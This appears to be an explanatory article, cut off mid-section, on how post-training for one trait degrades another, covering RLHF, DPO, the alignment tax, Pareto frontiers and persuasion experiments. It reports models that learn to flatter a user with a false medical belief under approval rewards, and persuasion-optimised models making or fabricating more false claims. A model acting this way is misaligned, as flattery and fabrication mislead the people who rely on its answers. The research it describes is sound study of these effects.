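# When post-training a language model for one desirable trait degrades another

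## How post-training changes a model's behaviour

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after its first, general training on text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, solve mathematical problems or talk in a friendlier way. Post-training can also worsen other traits that developers still want. For example, the model may state more falsehoods, express too much confidence, flatter its users or reason less well. Which side effects appear depends partly on what each training method rewards, and partly on the model's use of a single set of internal numbers to produce all its answers.

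A language model is a program that handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the various training methods as different ways of changing the same probability distribution over possible answers. The model computes these probabilities from its weights, which are adjustable numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them.

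Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model has wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should learn that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

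### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the tokens before it. For InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers. Later datasets are much larger and rely on machine-written text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used about 2.27 million examples for one small reasoning model, with answers generated by other language models.

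SFT trains a model to imitate examples, and its objective has no term for truth or for how the model answers prompts unlike those in the data. If an example contains a confident error, or leaves out a doubt that an expert would have raised, the model becomes more likely to do the same. SFT can also lower the quality of a model's answers when the examples are worse than what the model already produces. When Ettinger and colleagues gave a development version of their model further SFT on answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, its average score over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and all ten scores dropped.

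### Training on ratings

People often find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this in two steps. Ouyang and colleagues first showed labellers between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and asked for a ranking. They then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). For each pair of ranked answers the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

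loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers y_w is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if the reward for y_w is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

In the second step, the language model writes its own answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward therefore predicts labellers' approval, and truth affects it only as far as labellers notice and care about it. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. The reward also depends on the instructions labellers receive.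 For training, the InstructGPT team asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its own training data. A language model that maximizes the score without limit can drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates, or towards a few stock answers. RLHF therefore normally includes a penalty for drift:

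objective = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from, usually the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, one samples answers from π and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The coefficient β sets how strongly the training penalises divergence from π_ref. A given shift in probability incurs the same penalty whether it makes the answers more or less accurate, and the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training.

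Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective in fewer steps. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can train the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without training a separate reward model or generating new answers during training. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, except that β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) replaces r(x, y). Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The pair doesn't record why one answer was preferred, which may have been because it was more accurate, or just longer or more agreeable.

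Preference pairs can also come from models. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model about fifty times smaller. Training the model to imitate these preferred answers had made it worse, but DPO on the pairs raised its average score from 70.3 to 72.9. However, its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

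### Training on checked answers

*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The training used about 30,000 prompts, covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a word limit. The reward is 10 for an answer that passes and 0 for any other, minus the usual β × KL in both cases. For mathematics, the program checks only the final answer. Sound reasoning, a considerate tone and an honest expression of doubt don't raise the reward by themselves, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a confident mistake.

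The evidence on the drift penalty is mixed. In *Tulu 3*, models that drifted further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across a wider set of tests. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty, citing common practice, and reported neither instability nor over-optimization. Whether a model needs the penalty probably depends on the rest of the training recipe.

SFT and the usual form of DPO train a model on answers that someone else has supplied, which Zhao and colleagues call off-policy learning. RLHF and RLVR train it on answers it has just written, which they call on-policy learning. Off-policy training can introduce behaviour that the model would rarely produce by itself, while on-policy training mostly strengthens or weakens what the model already does some of the time.

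### One prompt under two reward schemes

Suppose a frightened parent tells a model that their daughter has a heavy cold, says they know antibiotics will clear it, and asks whether they can give her the ones left over from last year. Antibiotics won't clear the cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model has only two possible answers. The agreeable answer comforts the parent and says yes. The corrective answer explains why antibiotics won't help and lists the signs that call for a doctor. The starting model gives the agreeable answer with probability 0.30 and the corrective one with probability 0.70.

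A model might respond to a user's mistaken medical claim by agreeing, with probability 0.30, or by correcting it, with probability 0.70. One developer rewards user approval, so the agreeable answer gets a reward of 1 and the corrective answer gets 0. Another checks answers against a medical reference, which reverses the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula for the model that maximizes the RLHF objective: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.5, rewarding approval raises the probability of the agreeable answer from 0.30 to 0.76, while rewarding accuracy lowers it to about 0.05. With β at 2, which keeps the model closer to its starting probabilities, rewarding approval raises it only to 0.41.

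The penalty also explains why training doesn't make the model give the agreeable answer every time. With β at 0.5, a model that always gave that answer would have an expected reward of 1, a drift of 1.2 and a total of 0.40. The model that gives it with probability 0.76 has a drift of only 0.45 and a higher total, 0.54.

Developers of commercial models combine such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the considerations behind the company's rewards, and says their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. It also says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can favour agreeable answers. Neither scheme in the example rules out a third answer that comforts the parent and corrects the belief, but on-policy training can strengthen that answer only if the model sometimes writes it.

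The example treats the prompt as if it stood alone, and in a real model it does not. Each update has the form

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. No weights are set aside for worried parents. The weights that the update has just changed will also answer the next user's question about tax or a broken program. A shift towards agreeing with this parent may therefore spread to other people with other false beliefs, or disturb a skill that has nothing to do with medicine. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, attribute part of the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability after training for wanted behaviour, to updates that interfere with one another in this way.

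It is hard to predict how far an update will spread. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as written by a human or by an AI, to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The trained model became better at telling the two apart in newspaper and textbook material. But on chat messages, which the added examples did not include, it now tended to rank human and AI texts in the wrong order.

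### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and checkpoints

Full fine-tuning lets training change all of a model's weights. Developers can instead restrict the change, most commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) to save memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition, BA, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is very small. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts 98,304. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

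LoRA can change a model's behaviour on any subject, even though it freezes the original weights, because every prompt passes through the sum W₀ + BA. It still has a reputation for preserving old skills. In one test on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% under full fine-tuning and 0.6% under LoRA. The LoRA models also finished with lower average accuracy, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

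LoRA compares less favourably with full fine-tuning when the comparison accounts for how much each method learned. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and forgot about as much. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried many learning rates on GPT-2. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. LoRA's reputation for forgetting less may therefore come partly from comparisons at a single learning rate, where LoRA changes the model less.

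A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Developers save many and release few, and the choice among them is already a choice among traits. Some training runs for *Tulu 3* reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, against 87.6% for the released model of that size, but those versions tended to do worse on other tests. When developers publish the checkpoint from each stage, outsiders can also see at which stage a score rose or fell. These are scores for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that Ettinger and colleagues released:

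| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Scores on MATH and IFEval each fell two points during DPO and more than recovered in the last stage, while the AIME 2024 score rose and then fell. Testing only the final model would miss these changes. But AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a three-point change in its score may be noise.

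### How researchers measure a trait

The simplest measure is a benchmark with an answer key, where a program compares the model's answers to a fixed set of questions with the correct ones and calculates the percentage it got right. Even this score depends on which answer formats the program accepts. Lambert and colleagues found that accepting final answers in several formats, instead of one, could raise a model's MATH score by up to 10 points. A model that only changed how it writes answers after training could therefore seem to have lost mathematical ability.

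Traits such as warmth or helpfulness cannot be scored against an answer key, so researchers ask people to judge a model's answers. Labellers for Ouyang and colleagues graded answers from 1 to 7, marked specific faults such as invented facts, and chose between answers side by side. A model's win rate is the share of these side-by-side choices in which labellers prefer its answer. The largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of 85% against GPT-3. Human ratings can miss faults that the raters tend to overlook.

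Human judging is slow and expensive, so another language model often does it instead. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the scoring corrects for length so that longer answers do not gain an unfair advantage. Safety tests commonly use a trained classifier to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal. Model judges also supply rewards during training. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, used one to score open-ended chat during reinforcement learning. If similar judges provide both the reward and the test, a model can score higher by matching the preferences those judges share.

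Reports of gains and losses also mix percentage points with relative changes. During RLVR, the smallest *Tulu 3* model's score on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, a gain of 3.3 percentage points, or 3.9% in relative terms. Its share of wrong answers fell from 15.7% to 12.4%, a relative fall of 21%. In the same stage, its average safety score fell from 87.2% to 85.5%, a loss of 1.7 points. The safety loss is about half the size of the arithmetic gain in percentage points, but it looks negligible when the gain is reported as a 21% fall in errors.

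## What counts as a trade-off

A score that falls after post-training may reveal a real conflict between two traits, a fault in one training run or noise in the test. Someone who says that warmth costs accuracy, or that safety costs reasoning ability, could be making any of three claims:

- Loss: a wanted trait fell after training.
- Causation: the target trait, meaning the property that developers set out to increase, caused the fall.
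- Incompatibility: no known way of training a model reaches the desired levels of both traits at once.

Each claim is stronger than the last and needs different evidence. To show a loss, researchers have to test the model before and after training with the same questions, prompts and scoring rules, and use enough questions to distinguish a real drop from chance variation.

To show that training for a trait caused a decline elsewhere, researchers need a matched control, which is a copy of the starting model that goes through the same training on the same material, but without the target trait. If the target is warmth, the control might learn from the same answers rewritten in a neutral tone. If the starting model scores 80 on a mathematics test, the warm model 70 and the neutral control 72, then fine-tuning itself accounts for 8 points of the drop and warmth for only 2. Researchers who compared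 only the starting model and the warm model would attribute all 10 points to warmth. Two runs on identical data can also end with slightly different scores, so a gap of 2 points means little until researchers have repeated both kinds of training several times.

Incompatibility is much harder to show, because it is a claim about every known method. A single model that reaches both levels disproves it, and the evidence from a failed search is only as strong as the search was thorough. Anyone claiming incompatibility also has to specify the levels, since an accuracy of 80 may be compatible with a warmth of 60 but not with a warmth of 90. Occasionally, incompatibility follows from logic alone. If the model in the earlier antibiotics example could only agree or correct the mistake, it could not agree more often without correcting it less often. The conflict disappears if the model can also give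 a third answer, a kindly worded correction.

### The alignment tax

Much of the early discussion of such losses used the term "alignment tax". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a common worry that alignment may impose a "tax" by making models perform worse than unaligned ones. The paper's main test of this involved no training. Askell, Bai and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task, and compared the results with and without this prompt. Under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", they reported that on two tests of writing Python code, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better.

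Askell and colleagues also fine-tuned models to behave as if the prompt were present, a technique they called context distillation. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and the fine-tuning lowered scores a little at every model size. Changing the test's formatting affected scores much more. The team warned that stronger interventions might still harm performance.

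In work done at about the same time, Ouyang and colleagues found such a cost when they trained GPT-3 with RLHF. Labellers much preferred the new model's answers, but its scores fell on several public tests. The team worried that a high tax would encourage people to use models that were more capable and less aligned. Its remedy was to mix two kinds of update. At each step, the training added the usual RLHF gradient to a second gradient, which came from predicting ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 had seen in pretraining. These are scores for the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

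| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (does a conclusion follow from a passage?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

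The mixed updates undid most of the losses without lowering labellers' preference for the model's answers. They did roughly double the training time.

Sun and colleagues later gave the alignment tax a formal definition, for the case of safety training:

alignment tax = Φ(model before) − Φ(model after)

Φ is the score on a chosen set of general tests. A positive tax means the model got worse at them, and a negative tax means it got better. If Φ is the plain average of the first four tests in the table, the tax of RLHF is 51.6 − 44.4 = 7.2 points. This average is crude because it treats a point of translation quality as equal to a point of accuracy. The tax also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Without RTE, the only one of the four that improved, it would be 12.9 points.

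Gains on some tests can hide losses on others. A stricter version therefore counts every gain as zero:

losses-only tax = average over tests of max(0, score before − score after)

On the same four tests, RLHF has a losses-only tax of 9.7. After RLHF with pretraining updates, the ordinary tax is −2.5, a net gain, but the losses-only version still shows a tax of 1.3 because DROP and translation had not fully recovered. However, the losses-only version counts chance falls without letting chance rises cancel them, so even a model whose abilities had not changed would usually show a small tax.

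Both formulas compare one model before and after training, without a matched control, so they can't show that the target trait caused the loss. Sun and colleagues list several other possible contributors, including poor data, a badly specified objective, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity. The formulas also leave out other ways the developer could have trained the model. With InstructGPT, someone who saw only the first run could have taken the 7.2-point loss as an unavoidable effect of RLHF, but a second run with a different recipe recovered nearly all of it and pleased labellers just as much.

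### Dominance and the frontier

To compare runs that differ on two traits, researchers borrow two ideas from economics. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measured trait and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. Consider three invented models, each with a score out of 100 for warmth and for accuracy:

| Model | Warmth | Accuracy |
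|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 65 |

Model B dominates model C because it is both warmer and more accurate. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is more accurate and B is warmer, so the frontier among these three models consists of A and B. A developer who replaces A with B moves along the frontier, giving up 10 points of accuracy for 30 points of warmth. Model C is inside the frontier, so a developer who has it can improve both traits by switching to B.

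Now suppose that A is the starting model and C is the only model the developer has trained from it. C scores 20 points higher than A on warmth and 15 points lower on accuracy. Neither model dominates the other, so both lie on the frontier of the models compared, and the loss of accuracy looks like an unavoidable result of the gain in warmth. It becomes clear that C lost more accuracy than necessary only when someone trains B. B might also have lost more than necessary. If a new method produced a model with a warmth of 75 and an accuracy of 82, that model would dominate all three.

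"Frontier" can thus mean the best models researchers have compared or the best anyone could train. The incompatibility claim is about what known methods can attain, and comparing a few models gives only a lower bound on that. Tracing a frontier properly takes many runs with different settings.

Ouyang and colleagues tried two ways to recover the benchmark scores that a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model had lost. Raising β, the weight of the drift penalty, even to 100 times its usual value did not fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. Giving the pretraining updates more weight restored both scores with only a small fall in reward. A developer who had tried only the drift penalty might have concluded that following instructions conflicts with answering questions about a passage, when most of the apparent conflict came from the training recipe.

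Whether one model dominates another also depends on which traits researchers measure. On labellers' preferences and the first four tests in the InstructGPT table, the mixed recipe is at least as good as plain RLHF. On TruthfulQA it is worse, scoring 68.9 compared with 75.2. With that test included, neither model dominates, and a developer who cares about truthfulness has to choose between them.

### How later work changed the question

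Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define forgetting in the same way as the alignment tax but report it alongside a separate "alignment gain". The gain is the rise in the share of unseen answer pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. With both numbers, a reader can distinguish a run that lost little because it learned little from one that learned a lot while losing little.

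One experiment tested which training data caused the loss by sorting preference pairs into four groups, according to how strongly the starting model already leaned towards one of the two answers. Training on the group with the weakest leanings gave an alignment gain of 3.33 points and a general loss of 0.08. Training on the group with the strongest leanings gave the same gain but a loss of 0.84. The first result dominates the second, so at least some of the second loss was unnecessary for that gain. Training on another group gave a gain of 4.02 and a loss of 0.52. Neither this result nor the one with the smallest loss dominates the other, so choosing between them does involve a trade-off. The differences are all below one point, however, and repeating the training could change them.

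Before each step of safety training, Sun and colleagues' method removes the part of the gradient that would, to a first approximation, interfere with a small set of general tasks. When they applied it to SFT followed by DPO, the average gain across safety and general tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures alone don't establish dominance, because an average can rise while some of its parts fall.

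Other remedies modify the model after training. One is model merging, which combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Kim and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues, among others, studied it in 2024.

Researchers now often use a more specific term, "safety tax", for the loss caused by safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a separate heading for the term.

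### Hard cases

Almost any fine-tuning can make a model forget something. In the invented mathematics example, the neutral control lost 8 points without becoming any warmer, so that loss comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from warmth. The loss still matters to a developer who can get a warm model only by fine-tuning, but the general remedies, such as mixing in older material or changing the weights less, don't require accepting a colder model.

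Sometimes the developer intends the degradation. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. To limit misuse, it left material related to cyberattacks out of the training, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on that material.

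Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that hacking ability had risen during earlier development as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related content in two stages of training, removed that content from both, and kept the general coding tasks. The hacking test covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

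Moonshot wanted weaker hacking, so the 9.5-point difference is not an off-target loss. The score also rose overall, from 33.3% for Kimi K3, the model from which K3.1 Pro started, to 81%. The alignment-tax formula would therefore give 33.3 − 81 = −47.7, a large bonus. Only comparing the two versions shows the effect of removing the data. Training for a target trait can likewise hold back the score for a trait that developers want to keep, even if that score rises overall, and testing only before and after training would miss this.

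Leaving out the data could still have had an unwanted side effect, because people who defend software also need to find its flaws. Moonshot itself argues that open models help teams check old code. Finding out whether defenders lost anything would require comparing both versions on defensive work and ordinary programming as well as on attacks.

A model may also keep a skill but stop using it by default. After Ouyang and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-3, its score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained no worked examples, but barely changed, from 35.3 to 35.9, when it contained four. The fine-tuned model could evidently still do the task when examples showed what kind of answer to give. Part of the fall may be due to style, because DROP scores an answer by comparing its words with a short reference answer, so a correct reply in a full sentence can lose marks.

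Whether this counts as a loss depends on the trait in question. The model's best performance held up, but its answers to questions asked without examples scored lower. RLHF did more damage. After it, the model scored 13.1 without examples and 27.8 with them, so adding examples to the prompt no longer brought it back to GPT-3's level. Testing under both conditions helps to distinguish a change in the model's default behavior from a loss of ability.

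Bad training data can cause large losses without any trade-off. If a developer mistakenly fine-tunes a model on a file of wrong answers, accuracy falls and no desirable trait improves. The development version of Olmo 3 that got worse on all ten tests after imitating another model's answers is another example, at least as measured by those tests.

Mixed cases are easier to misread. Suppose a developer trains a model on warm answers that happen to contain more factual mistakes than the neutral answers they replace. The model becomes warmer and less accurate, which looks like a trade-off between warmth and accuracy. A control model trained on neutral answers with the same mistakes would lose just as much accuracy, which would show that the mistakes caused the loss. The developer could then correct the mistakes and keep the warmth.

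## Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

Developers may want a persuasive model for negotiations, charity appeals or public-health campaigns. The main evidence on how making models more persuasive affects their accuracy comes from a very large experiment with human participants and a training experiment with a simulated juror. In both, some methods that made models more persuasive also led them to make more false claims. The results differ on whether the false claims contributed to the persuasion.

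### Belief change, false claims and pressure

In this research, persuasiveness means how much a model changes people's beliefs. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, let them talk to a model that argues for it, and ask again. A persuasive effect of 5 points means that, on a 0–100 scale, these people ended up an average of 5 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation. The measure doesn't take into account whether the model's position is true.

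Suppose a model argues for a new railway line and writes that it will save commuters 40 minutes, when the real figure is 15. This false claim is deception if the model can tell that the figure is wrong and uses it anyway. If the model has confused two figures without noticing, it is an error researchers call hallucination. The model might also pressure a listener by telling her that she ought to be 90% in favour by now, which need not involve a false claim. Fact-checking can catch the wrong figure, but it can't show whether the model was deceiving anyone, and it doesn't detect the pressure.

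### An experiment on political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, as some took part more than once). Most participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to support one of 707 political positions. Control groups mostly chatted with a model about dogs, office work or another non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

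To measure accuracy, the team had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic scores correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). All the messages in that sample came from one model, so the scoring may work less well on other models' messages.

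Scores for the same model also varied between experiments. GPT-4.5's claims were 70% accurate in the second experiment and 81% in the third. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reuses the fact-checking procedure, notes that results from different studies may differ partly because the information available online has changed. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

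The second experiment tested two ways of making a model more persuasive, one of which was SFT. The team discarded conversations with the least persuasive models, then kept the quarter in which people's views had shifted furthest beyond what their background and starting opinion predicted. It trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate 9,270 of these conversations.

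The other method used a reward model, which the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This kind of selection doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies. In the third experiment, the team applied it to four closed commercial models, with 20 candidates per turn. The table shows the effect of each method in points, with the change in the number of claims per conversation:

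| Method | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply selection, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 | +1.15 |
| SFT, Llama models | +0.26 (not reliable) | +4.89 | +0.42 |
| Reply selection, closed models | +0.80 | −0.30 (not reliable) | +0.32 (borderline) |

The untreated Llama models moved opinions by only about 7.3 points, so the effect of reply selection on their persuasiveness was sizeable by comparison. It made the 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it also led to about two more inaccurate claims in every hundred.

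This comparison is good evidence that choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness caused the fall in accuracy. The experiment assigned participants to versions at random, and the versions with and without selection had the same weights and prompts. The accuracy figures leave out conversations without checkable claims, which made up about a quarter of the Llama conversations. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer used the same reward model to change the weights. The loss of accuracy might be larger, because training could make a model write replies that would almost never appear among 12 candidates.

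By contrast, SFT made the Llama models more accurate but not reliably more persuasive. Many of the training examples came from GPT-4o, whose claims were 85% accurate in the first experiment, compared with 74% for the larger Llama model. Imitating GPT-4o may have improved the Llama models' accuracy, even though the team selected the examples for persuasiveness. Training another copy on randomly chosen conversations from the same source models would provide a matched control.

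Some participants talked to Llama models that combined SFT with reply selection. The two methods' effects on persuasion were roughly additive. If their effects on accuracy were too, the combination would make a Llama model about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 points more accurate than the untreated version, even though reply selection alone lowers accuracy.

The study's largest loss of accuracy was between two versions of GPT-4o, and its cause is the least certain. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Random assignment shows that the two versions differed, but not why. OpenAI had changed the post-training in ways that outsiders can't see, and the experiment provides no evidence that the company was aiming for persuasiveness. A change in style or training data could have affected both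 scores.

Persuasiveness and accuracy can also improve together. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o were more persuasive and more accurate than Grok-3, whose claims were 69% accurate. Among models given the same basic chat training, a tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with gains of about 1.8 points in persuasion and 5 points in accuracy.

### More claims and more errors

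Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of the persuasive effect to what they call information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They randomly assigned models one of eight prompts, each using a different persuasion strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, to present facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

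The same prompt lowered accuracy, by very different amounts in different models. These are its effects in the third experiment, compared with the average of the other seven prompts:

| Model | Extra claims per conversation | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8 | +1.8 | −5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 14 | +5.0 | −10 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | more than 15 | +3.6 | −16 |
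| Grok-3 | 22 | +2.8 | −28 |

GPT-4.5 lost about 2 points of accuracy for each point of persuasion it gained, while Grok-3 lost about 10. The gains in persuasion are uncertain, especially for Grok-3, but the losses of accuracy clearly differ between models. This pattern would not occur if each point of persuasion gained always lowered accuracy by the same amount.

Models may make these errors because they run out of reliable facts. *How do AI models persuade?* (2025), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests this explanation but leaves it for future research. For example, if a model knows ten well-established facts about a proposed railway line, but a prompt or a reward model pushes it to make 25 claims, it has to use weaker material for the other 15. On this account, the false claims result from making many claims and need not be persuasive themselves.

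To test whether falsehood makes a model more persuasive, the team prompted the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, from about 25% to about 27%. Persuasion changed by −0.73 points (95% confidence interval −1.74 to +0.28), so the extra fabrication brought little or no benefit. The test was weak because inaccuracy rose so little, and it can't show what far more invented evidence would do.

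A second analysis compared the average persuasive effect in each experimental condition with its average numbers of total and inaccurate claims. For the third experiment, the fitted equation was approximately

persuasion = constant + 0.31 × total claims − 0.30 × inaccurate claims

According to this equation, one more accurate claim adds 0.31 points, while one more inaccurate claim raises both counts and so adds only 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 points. The second experiment found an effect in the same direction, but with less precision. Both analyses compare whole conditions, and models that make more errors may be less persuasive for other reasons. Still, neither supports the idea that false claims are more persuasive than true ones.

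The team also estimated the effect of combining all the methods. It used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of language model, prompt, post-training and personal information about the listener would be, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.5 claims each, compared with 5.6, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims and sixteen accurate ones per conversation, instead of one and five. The estimate covers several methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

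If false claims are only a by-product, a developer might be able to remove them and keep most of the persuasive effect. This should be easier when many true points support the position. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the position itself is false. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, a loss of persuasiveness that a developer may want.

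### Training a model to convince a juror

Other experiments did change the persuading model's weights. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade a larger one, and found that the trained model learned to include more information. But the topics were open-ended, which makes it hard to tell which claims a model has made up.

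In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by using records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each of their 1,221 cases had a fixed list of evidence. A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played the juror. Over three rounds, the prosecutor argued for conviction, and the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. If the prosecutor cited a witness or document that wasn't on the list, the researchers could count it as a fabrication.

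The reward was

reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief + 0.1 × format score

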